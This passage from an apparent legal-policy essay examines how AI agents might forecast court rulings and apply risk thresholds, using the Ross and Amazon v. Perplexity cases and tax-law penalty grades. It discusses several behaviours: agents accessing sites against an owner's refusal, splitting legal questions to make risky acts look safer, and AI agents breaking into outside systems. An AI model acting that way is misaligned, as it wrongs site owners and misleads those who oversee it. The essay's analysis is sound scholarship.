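The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard the Ross case on June 11, 2026. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Third Circuit sets oral argument for June 11 in 1st appeal* (2026) describes it as the first appeal on whether AI training is fair use. The court also had to consider whether headnotes are original enough for copyright. After the argument, Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model* suggested the ruling could affect much more than legal research. But its reach may be limited because, as Jahner (2026) points out in *First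 AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, Ross's tool doesn't generate text, headnotes are relatively uncreative, and Ross competed with Westlaw more directly than the large AI companies compete with authors.

By then the law had changed again. In April 2026 the Third Circuit had decided that UpCodes, an online database of building codes, was probably allowed to republish copyrighted technical standards that the codes incorporate. Ross relied heavily on this decision. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* warns that it may also help Thomson Reuters, because the standards' owner lost partly for failing to prove harm to its market, while Thomson Reuters appeared to have stronger evidence. The UpCodes decision came after Ross copied the headnotes, so no forecaster could have consulted it at the time.

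### Amazon and the Comet browser

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with a built-in assistant that can shop for its user. With the user's permission, the assistant works inside the user's password-protected Amazon account. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorize Perplexity's AI products to use the store. Perplexity went ahead and declined to label the assistant's visits in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block them. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California statute.

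The dispute is a larger version of the shoe-shop example, and the closest precedent supported the shop's position. Power Ventures, a company that combined people's social media accounts in one place, logged in to Facebook with users' passwords and consent, and continued after Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held that continuing after the letter violated the statute, because the users' permission was no longer enough.

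A forecaster who read that case before Comet's release would have expected Amazon to win. *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service* (2026), a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, criticizes Amazon as a monopolist that labels popular automation "unauthorized", but still describes its allegations as "straightforward" under this statute.

Orin Kerr, a law professor whose work on computer trespass the Ninth Circuit has quoted, set out a respectable argument for the other side in Reason's *AI Agents and the CFAA*. He thinks a person who borrows a password is authorized only while acting as the account holder's agent, just as an employee given a key to her employer's house to feed his pets may enter only for that purpose. Kerr also questioned whether a shopping account is private in the relevant sense. Facebook's password protected private messages, whereas a shop may ask customers to log in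 mainly to track them or calculate postage. He wrote this after the appeal court had heard argument, but did not seriously predict the ruling.

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney followed the precedent, *Power Ventures*, and found "strong evidence" of a violation. *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, explains that she thought Amazon's refusal decided the matter whether or not its customers had agreed. She ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had collected, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The Ninth Circuit suspended the order during the appeal.

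Riley (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI* that a judge at the appeal hearing in June worried about "unintended consequences". This sign of a different result would have helped someone forecasting the ruling, but Amazon's lawsuit was already seven months old.

On August 4 the Ninth Circuit overturned the order. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* describes the ruling as the first by a federal appeals court on whether AI agents acting for users can legally access online platforms. The judges held that Perplexity had probably not "accessed" Amazon's computers, because the customers had done so through their own computers, using the assistant as a tool. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, explains that the judges distinguished *Power Ventures* on this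 ground. They also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour, because Amazon's theory might have exposed ordinary users to prosecution. They did not decide whether the customer's permission outweighs the shop's refusal.

A forecaster could have carefully predicted whose permission would count and still missed the issue that decided the appeal. As with the word "mother", new technology created the doubt, this time by separating the person who wants something from the machine that gets it. Courts have faced versions of this problem before. In comments published with McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, an internet-law professor, recalls a case in which a court treated viewers, not the cable company, as the makers of the recordings stored on the company's machines. In a 2007 case, Ticketmaster won against a company that supplied ticket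 brokers with software to buy up scarce tickets. Goldman thinks that case might help Amazon on other legal grounds.

This reasoning creates a problem for law-following AI. O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to impose duties on AI agents themselves, but the Ninth Circuit described Perplexity's assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". An agent that checked only whether it would itself violate this statute could conclude that it never can. It has to check instead whether its user or its maker would be acting unlawfully, and their interests may conflict. Treating customers as the ones who access the store helped Perplexity, but the judges added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate its users' access through its terms of service. An agent designed to protect its user would therefore have to predict the user's liability separately from its maker's.

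### After the appeal

The August ruling was also partly a forecast. A court deciding whether to grant an order before trial considers who is likely to win, and the Ninth Circuit concluded only that Amazon was unlikely to succeed on the evidence so far. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) call the decision an early and influential guidepost for retailers, but the judges expressly limited it to the meaning of access under this statute and to the assistant's use of Amazon's website. They left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds.

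Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court declined on September 10 (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). Amazon then rewrote its complaint, and it claims that Perplexity's own servers contradict what the company told the appeal judges (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon also blocked Muse, Meta's AI, from its store.

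Perplexity asked the trial court to dismiss the new complaint. At a hearing on November 20, the judge suggested that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By December 1, the judge had cut some claims but allowed those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to continue (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The decision lets Amazon try to prove those claims but doesn't establish that Perplexity broke the law.

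The same purchase might therefore be legal or illegal depending on the customer's device, or on which computer sends the request to the shop. The customer is unlikely to know which computer that is. Her agent may not have this information either unless its maker provides it, and more legal training data would not supply it.

A forecaster in September 2026 who knew only the August ruling could reasonably have given Perplexity's assistant a high chance of being lawful under this statute, while one a year earlier could reasonably have given it a low chance. An agent that got one forecast and stored it would have followed whichever one it received.

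### How often forecasts fail

The four disputes were chosen because judges disagreed or changed the law, so they can't show how often a careful forecast fails. Four appeals in which judges easily applied an old precedent could make prediction look almost infallible. Famous cases are especially misleading because they are often famous for overturning what lawyers expected. All four disputes also led to court rulings, so they leave out the patients whose doctors warned them, the websites that welcomed software agents, and the people who never complained.

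One surprising result also doesn't prove that a forecast was bad. If a lawyer in 2025 had given Amazon a 75% chance of winning in the Ninth Circuit, she would have put the chance of its loss there at one in four. A researcher would need to check many of her forecasts to find out whether her probabilities were too high.

Hindsight also makes the reconstructed forecasts less reliable. Someone who knows that Montgomery won will notice *Pearce* and the 1998 guidance more readily than a lawyer who read them in 1999 among dozens of other sources. A fairer test would take a random sample of planned actions, record forecasts before anyone acted, and wait for the rulings, though many of the actions would never lead to one. Lera and colleagues found that property disputes were the hardest of seven areas to predict. This is better evidence about frequency, but it too covers only lawsuits.

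By contrast, the 2026 intrusions in which AI agents broke into outside organisations' computer systems did not involve a subtle question about what the law meant. This supports the reply that much of law's value comes from clear cases.

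## Turning a forecast into a limit on action

An agent with an accurate forecast still needs a rule for acting on it. Suppose the shopping agent learns that there is about a 20% chance that a court would find the shoe-shop login unlawful. To decide whether to log in, it needs an action threshold, a predicted probability of unlawfulness above which it must not act, or must ask first. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act contains no such threshold, and judges have not added one. A critic can therefore argue that prediction only moves the law's vagueness elsewhere, because lawyers who used to disagree about the words "without authorization" would now disagree about how the developer built the predictor and why the threshold is 25% and not 10%.

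This is less damaging if people can see, test and correct the developer's choices more easily than a court's choice of how to read a vague word.

### Choices behind a single number

The developer of a predictor must choose which court's rulings to predict before the predictor can give a probability. In 2015, a police officer who searched a database in exchange for money was probably committing computer fraud in Georgia but probably not in California, so a forecast of the ruling had to specify the court.

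The developer also has to choose the date of the ruling that the agent predicts. If the agent predicts what a court would rule today, it will miss changes in the law like the one that decided Nadine Montgomery's case. To predict the final ruling, several years from now, it also has to guess at new judges and new precedents.

The result also depends on whose version of the facts the predictor receives, and on whether the developer counts the chance that the shop never sues. O'Keefe and colleagues would stop an agent from counting on bribes or pardons, but their list doesn't include the chance that a shop never checks its records.

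Some invented numbers show how much these choices matter. Suppose either of two courts might hear a dispute over the login. The agent's predictor gives a 10% risk that the first would find the login unlawful and a 45% risk that the second would. The developer thinks the case has a 70% chance of going to the first court and a 30% chance of going to the second. The combined risk is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 45% = 20.5%.

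| What the developer counts | Predicted risk | 25% threshold | 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both courts, weighted 70/30 | 20.5% | Permits | Forbids |
| Both courts, weighted 50/50 | 27.5% | Forbids | Forbids |
| Only the stricter court | 45% | Forbids | Forbids |
| Both courts, weighted 70/30, and a 5% chance that the shop sues | About 1% | Permits | Permits |

Two developers could agree about the statute, the precedents and each court's likely ruling, and still give their agents opposite instructions because they disagree about which court will hear the case. With a 25% threshold, the instruction changes once the chance that the stricter court hears it passes about 43%. That chance depends on where the shop's lawyers prefer to file, which has nothing to do with whether the shop may exclude software agents.

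The last row of the table is the most troubling because counting the chance of a lawsuit makes almost any quiet intrusion look acceptable, and the intrusions nobody would notice look best. A developer who wants the agent to respect property has to leave that chance out.

### Thresholds and prices

Instead of using a threshold, an agent could compare expected costs and benefits, as O'Keefe suggested in a 2022 sketch. Suppose a court would award the shop $200 if it found the login unlawful. With a 20.5% risk of that ruling, the expected cost is $41. The agent would not log in for a customer who values its help at $30, but it would for one in a hurry who values it at $60. If the agent also counted the 5% chance of a lawsuit, the expected cost would fall to about $2, and it would log in for both customers.

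The law professor Robert Cooter analysed this difference in "Prices and Sanctions" (1984). A sanction is a penalty for doing what is forbidden, while a price is a payment required for doing what is permitted. A sanction makes the cost of an act jump at the line between permitted and forbidden conduct, whereas under a price the cost rises gradually as someone does more. Cooter thought that economists who treat all law as a list of prices overlook that some misbehaviour should be forbidden even to people willing to pay for it.

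An expected-cost rule lets an AI override the shop's refusal whenever the customer wants the shoes enough to outweigh the expected cost, an amount that the shop didn't set and may never receive. A threshold comes closer to respecting the refusal, because an act that exceeds it stays off limits no matter how much the customer wants the shoes.

Cooter recommended sanctions where officials know how people should behave but can't measure the harm in each case, and prices where officials can measure the harm but don't know how much of the activity is best. It would be hard to measure how much one automated login harms the shop, so a threshold seems more suitable here. But Cooter also observed that people facing a sanction respond more to where the line is than to moderate changes in the penalty. The choice of threshold therefore matters a great deal, and the statute doesn't specify one.

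A single threshold is flawed because it treats a 20% chance of breaking a minor rule like a 20% chance of destroying a hospital's records. O'Keefe and colleagues think it is much more important for agents to refrain from murder than from jaywalking, and a developer could set lower thresholds for more important laws. This brings back some weighing of consequences, but the developer would do it once for each kind of law and could publish the result. The agent wouldn't redo the calculation for each customer who wants to go ahead.

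A threshold also leaves the shop to bear the remaining risk. If the agent logs in at 20.5% and a court later rules against it, the shop has been wronged by an act the threshold allowed. A developer could reduce this burden by promising to compensate owners whenever an act that passed the threshold turns out to be unlawful. The agent would still use the threshold, not the prospect of compensation, to decide whether to act.

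Raskolnikov (2017), in *Probabilistic Compliance*, gives another reason to separate the chance of a lawsuit from the chance of being in the wrong. Economists often recommend multiplying damages to make up for wrongs that go undetected. If victims notice one wrong in twenty, the wrongdoer pays twenty times the harm. Raskolnikov argues that courts shouldn't do the same for legal uncertainty. Suppose someone acts with a 20% chance of being found in the wrong and faces five times the usual damages. On average, he will pay as much as someone who certainly broke the law. If he takes more care and cuts the risk to 10%, the multiplier rises to ten and his average payment stays the same, so multiplying damages would turn a vague standard into an outright ban.

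### Many small risks

Philosophers have a similar difficulty with absolute constraints, prohibitions that hold however much good would come of breaking them. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Smith and Jackson (2006) imagine a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot him, and nobody knows for certain whether he means to kill them. If it is always wrong to kill an innocent person but sometimes right to kill an attacker, the constraint alone doesn't tell a bystander what to do.

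If the constraint forbids any risk of killing an innocent person, it forbids driving to work, but if it applies only when the bystander is certain, it almost never applies. It therefore needs a threshold somewhere in between. Suppose the bystander may shoot a skier whose chance of being innocent is below 5%, and there are two skiers on separate slopes, each with a 4% chance of being innocent. The bystander may shoot either one. But if the two chances are independent, shooting both carries a risk of almost 8% of killing at least one innocent person, so the rule permits each shot considered separately but forbids taking both.

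An AI agent would face this problem constantly because it acts so often. Suppose it makes 100 purchases, each with a 2% risk of being unlawful. If each raises a separate legal question, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, even though every purchase is below a 10% risk threshold.

If one legal question governs all 100 purchases, such as whether a customer's permission is enough, the risk of any violation remains 2%, but an unfavourable answer makes all 100 purchases unlawful. The expected number of violations is two whether the purchases share one legal question or carry independent risks. With independent risks, the agent will probably commit a few violations, whereas with a shared question it will probably commit none but might commit 100. For a developer whose agents serve a million customers, a shared question means a 2% chance of a million unlawful logins,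 because the ruling would apply retroactively to all of them.

One possible remedy is to apply the threshold to the agent's conduct as a whole. But to keep the total risk at 2% over 100 separate questions, the agent would have to refuse any purchase with a risk above about 0.02%. No predictor of court rulings is nearly that precise. In ordinary lawsuits, even forecasts made with more than 90% confidence were wrong 3% to 5% of the time, so the agent would end up doing almost nothing.

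It also isn't obvious that the risks should be added together. If the 100 purchases involve 100 shops, each shop faces a 2% risk of being wronged, and its owner can fairly say that the agent's other purchases are not their concern. People accept this reasoning about driving, where every trip slightly endangers strangers but nobody has to stop after a certain number of trips. But a developer who releases a million agents can be nearly certain that they will wrong some shop owners, and the small size of each risk doesn't excuse that. A sensible compromise might be to apply the threshold to each act, while tracking which acts depend on the same legal question and demanding much more certainty about questions that govern many acts.

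Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory* that ignoring risks below a threshold makes decisions depend on how a person divides up the possibilities. In the shoe-shop case, the login might violate a federal computer statute, a state computer statute or the shop's property rights. If the risk of violating each is 8% and the risks are independent, each falls below a 10% threshold, but the chance of violating at least one is about 22%. An agent that wanted to complete the purchase could therefore make it look safer by splitting the legal question into smaller parts. To prevent this, the developer has to specify in advance what counts as one act and one risk.

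These problems don't prove that thresholds are irrational. *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* tries to use stochastic dominance to answer the complaint that any particular threshold seems arbitrary. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of goodness and more likely to reach some. This approach is appealing because it derives a threshold from a general requirement of rationality, but it still needs a ranking of the possible outcomes. People who disagree about how bad it is to ignore a shop's refusal will rank those outcomes differently.

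### A precise line that nobody discovered

The critic's argument is strongest on the threshold. Vague words have borderline cases, and no sharp line separates those from the clear ones. For example, there is no exact height at which a man stops being clearly tall and becomes a doubtful case. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, and it is a problem for a plan to use the predictor only in unclear cases. If clear cases are those in which competent lawyers agree, the developer has to decide which lawyers are competent and whether nineteen out of twenty counts as agreement.

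The difficulty remains when the forecast is a probability. An equally careful predictor might give 17% or 28% instead of 20.5%, and the evidence may support only a range from 15% to 30%. The 25% threshold falls inside that range, so it is unclear whether the login passes. The developer could tell the agent to use the top of the range, but would then have to decide how much confidence the range should express, and there is no natural choice for that either.

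Davis, in *Concept of Legal Uncertainty*, finds at least five distinct senses of legal uncertainty in one small example. Someone describes a car accident to ten people and asks each how likely the victim is to win in court. If all ten say 50%, the outcome is uncertain. If all ten say 10%, or all ten say 90%, it seems more certain. An agent that simply averaged the answers would treat ten people who all said 50% the same as a group split evenly between 10% and 90%, even though only the second group disagrees.

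A developer can end the regress by stipulating a number, as lawmakers often do. They may set a driving age of seventeen, for example, even though people mature at different ages. Levmore (2021), in *Probabilistic Disclosures for Corporate and other Law*, compares that age limit with a rule that people may drive when they are mature. The maturity rule might work in a family, but a large legal system does better with a fixed age because it gives people more information.

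Raskolnikov describes how US officials did the same with a vague phrase in tax law. In 2004 Congress imposed harsh tax treatment on American companies that moved abroad, but spared those with "substantial business activities" in their new country. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) first interpreted the phrase with a list of factors, some examples and a safe harbour. They then kept a list of factors but dropped the explanations. Their last version, made final in 2015, was a plain rule that requires 25% of the company group's employees, pay, assets and income to be in the new country. Officials could not have derived that figure from the word "substantial", but it finally let companies tell whether they met the test.

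An action threshold can similarly turn a vague statutory phrase into a precise figure that Congress never wrote. In an example from Raskolnikov, a company can sell a business tax-free if it transfers "substantially all" of its assets. Its lawyer's best single interpretation is 60%, but the true line probably lies between 50% and 70%, and almost certainly between 40% and 80%. As the company transfers more, its chance of satisfying a court therefore rises slowly at first, steeply around 60%, and slowly again after that. An agent that accepted at most a 25% risk of falling short would transfer between 60% and 70% of the assets, and one that accepted at most a 5% risk would transfer more.

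Unlike a developer who chooses the same figure, the Treasury had the authority to set its threshold at 25%. Congress had given officials the power to interpret the statute, they acted in public, and companies could challenge the result. A developer who sets a threshold in private decides how much risk a shop must bear without asking the shop or anyone who represents it. A regulator or legislature could provide the missing authority by setting the threshold itself.

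### What can be checked

The best reply to the relocation argument is that a developer can test a predictor in ways that nobody can test the words "without authorization", although no one will try the same login case a hundred times to see how often the shop wins. Lawsky argues in *Probably?* that when tax lawyers give a position a certain chance of success, they are usually describing how strongly they believe a court would uphold it, not a long-run frequency. Raskolnikov agrees, but adds that we can reconcile the two ideas by imagining many experts who must each say exactly where a vague law draws its line.

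Beliefs can still be well or badly calibrated. If the predictor gives a group of acts a 20% chance of being found unlawful and courts find 40% of them unlawful, it underestimates the risk, and the developer can adjust it. The developer can also record which facts the agent supplied, which court it specified and which version of the predictor it used. If the shop later sues, a judge can check whether the agent left out the written refusal. When a court changes the law, as the Ninth Circuit did for shopping agents in August 2026, the developer can update every copy the same day.

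These tests are less sensitive than a threshold requires. If a calibrated predictor gave a 20% risk in each of 100 separate disputes, the observed share of adverse rulings could easily fall between 12% and 28% by chance. With a hundred rulings, we could therefore rule out a true rate of 40%, but couldn't tell whether the rate was below a 25% threshold. For a new question such as access by software agents, there may be fewer than ten rulings, and the disputes that reach judgment are unusual.

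Testing cannot show how much risk of wronging the shop is acceptable, so the reply works for the forecast but not for the threshold. Prediction separates how a court is likely to rule, which evidence can answer, from how much risk to accept, which someone has to decide. A lawyer who says that a login is "probably fine" mixes the two questions.

Commercial pressure could undo some of this advantage. Raskolnikov argues that because compliance costs money, clients push their lawyers to read vague standards leniently, and these readings become steadily more lenient unless the government steps in. Lawyers' views of a new standard also often converge without official guidance, which makes the law seem more certain than it is. AI companies would face the same pressure, since customers may prefer the agent that refuses least. A developer could satisfy them by raising the published threshold, or by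 using a predictor that gives slightly lower risk estimates, which is harder for outsiders to notice.

A precise forecast may also remove a margin of safety. Lawsky suggests that if taxpayers dislike uncertainty, making tax law more predictable might reduce compliance, presumably because people who can't tell where the line is stay further away from it. In Raskolnikov's simulations, however, greater certainty generally produces more compliance. Both are theoretical results about human taxpayers. An agent allowed to do anything with a predicted risk below 25% would not avoid uncertainty unless its developer designed it to, so it would take risks right up to that limit whenever doing so helped its user.

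### Grades of legal strength in US tax law

US tax law already sorts legal positions by their chance of success. The IRS can add a 20% penalty to the unpaid tax that results from a substantial understatement, which for an individual is one that exceeds the greater of $5,000 or 10% of the correct tax. But a taxpayer whose position was wrong can generally avoid the penalty if the position was strong enough. These rules appear in the US federal regulations (eCFR, *Substantial understatement of income tax*).

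The regulations give only one of the three main grades a number. A position is "more likely than not" correct if it has more than a 50% chance of being upheld. "Substantial authority" is a lower grade, which requires the legal sources supporting the position to have substantial weight relative to those against it. "Reasonable basis" is lower still. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) describes it as "significantly higher than not frivolous" and adds that a merely arguable position doesn't qualify.

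Practitioners supply the other percentages, and they don't always agree. Wood (2019), in *The Uneasy Topic of Tax Opinion Standards*, puts substantial authority at about 40% and reasonable basis at about one in three. *Seven Reasons*, published by his law firm, Wood LLP, puts reasonable basis at roughly 20% or 25%. The Federal Bar Association's slides *Reliance on Authorities Penalties and Penalty Defenses* (2022) put it at 20% or more and use one in three for a separate grade, "realistic possibility of success".

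| Grade | Regulations | Practitioners |
|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | Over 50% | Over 50% |
| Substantial authority | No percentage | About 40% |
| Reasonable basis | No percentage | 20% to about 33% |

Lawyers also use a grade called "should", which Wood puts at about 60% or higher. Smith notes in *Tax opinion confidence levels* that this grade has no direct basis in the tax code or regulations. So even here, people have put numbers on words that officials did not quantify.

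Still, the tax rules show that a legal system can make many of the necessary choices in public. Under the regulation, the chance of escaping an audit is irrelevant to whether a position has substantial authority or a reasonable basis. A stricter rule for tax shelters in the U.S. Code requires the taxpayer's belief to rest on the facts and law that exist when the return is filed, and to concern only the chances of success on the merits. A developer would need to give the shopping agent a similar rule about lawsuits that the shop might never bring.

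The regulation also resolves most of the questions about courts, dates and sources. The taxpayer's residence generally doesn't affect which cases count toward substantial authority, except that controlling precedent from her own federal appeals court is enough to establish it. She can use the law as it stood either when she filed the return or on the last day of the tax year. Statutes, regulations and court decisions count as authority, but treatises and lawyers' opinions don't. A good argument from the wording of the statute can be enough by itself. There can be substantial authority for more than one position on the same question, so the grade doesn't require unclear law to have one right answer.

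The rules on the facts behind an opinion are useful too. Wood explains that a lawyer who can't honestly give a strong opinion may be tempted to change the facts it assumes, for example by supposing that two related companies are unrelated. Under Treasury regulations, a taxpayer can't avoid penalties by relying on advice based on unreasonable assumptions. The advice must take all the pertinent facts into account, and the taxpayer must have received it before claiming to rely on it. A comparable rule for AI agents would require the forecast to come before the act and to include the shop's written refusal.

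Tax grades are a poor source for the agent's threshold. At Wood's figure of 40%, a position with substantial authority would probably lose in court. An agent that used this threshold would log in despite a 60% chance that doing so was unlawful. Such a low threshold is tolerable in tax law because it only determines whether there is a penalty, and a taxpayer who loses still has to pay the tax. Taxpayers also have to file a return, so they have to take a position. The shopping agent can usually choose not to log in, and repaying the shop later doesn't undo the intrusion.

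In tax, as elsewhere, a conclusion can be unlikely even when each step toward it is more likely than not. Suppose the login is lawful only if the customer may delegate access to software and the shop's letter had no legal effect. If the first condition has a 51% chance of holding, and the second has a 51% chance given the first, the chance that both hold is about 26%.

Explicit grades also don't prevent people from shopping for better ones. Wood writes that some clients keep changing advisers until they hear the answer they want, and that two competent advisers can reach different grades. He doubts that honest advisers could differ by more than a few grades unless one of them had the facts or the law wrong. A user with several AI agents could shop among them within seconds by giving the login to whichever agent was willing. To prevent this, developers would need a common threshold and some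 shared test of their predictors.

### Getting an answer without guessing

Often the agent can avoid relying on a forecast, most simply by abstaining. If it declines to log in, the customer can spend a few minutes buying the shoes herself, or the agent can try a shop that allows agents. Abstaining makes sense when it does little harm and the possible wrong would be hard to undo. But where the law requires action, abstaining carries a legal risk too. An agent that runs a company's payroll can't respond to doubt about a tax rule by paying nobody, and Dr McLellan broke the law by what she left unsaid.

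The agent could instead ask the owner. If the shop agrees, the login is clearly authorized however courts later define "authorization", so the agent doesn't need a forecast. Websites could speed this up by publishing machine-readable rules for agents. In the example, the shop has already refused, but it might reconsider if the agent offered to identify itself, limit its visits or pay a fee. Owners can also refuse for reasons that have little to do with protecting their property, such as keeping out a competitor. If agents always accepted a refusal, owners would have control over them that the law may not grant.

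Officials sometimes answer questions in advance. A taxpayer can ask the IRS for a ruling on her own situation, and under the regulation a favourable ruling counts as substantial authority for her position. It doesn't protect her if she misstated or left out an important fact. If the IRS withdraws the ruling, or a new statute or Supreme Court decision overrides it, the ruling normally stops counting as authority from that date. This is less harsh than a court decision, which usually applies to past actions too.

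However, such rulings can be hardest to get where people need them most. According to an article in Tax Notes, a journal for tax professionals, a unique or difficult question may fall outside the matters on which the IRS will rule. Many taxpayers feel they can get a ruling only on questions where they don't really need one.

A no-action letter gives less assurance. Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, for instance, may write that they wouldn't recommend enforcement against a company that did what it described. The company learns what those officials intend, but the letter doesn't settle what the law means or stop a private party from suing. Even if a regulator issued such letters about software agents, the shoe shop could still sue the customer or the developer.

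A declaratory judgment settles the law between the parties before anyone acts, but it is as slow as other lawsuits. In *MedImmune v. Genentech* (2007), the US Supreme Court allowed a drug company to challenge a patent while continuing to pay royalties under protest, so the company didn't have to risk breaking the law to get a ruling. An agent can't certify a question to a state's highest court, because only a court already hearing a case can do that.

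No customer would bring such a lawsuit over one pair of shoes, but her agent's developer has more reason to, because a single legal question may govern millions of logins. A small legal risk is most dangerous in such cases, and an authoritative answer is most worth paying for, because one adverse ruling would apply to every login at once. Perplexity knew before it released Comet that Amazon refused to admit its products. It could have asked a court to declare its customers' rights and kept its assistant out of Amazon's store until the court ruled, though it would have given up months or years of business.
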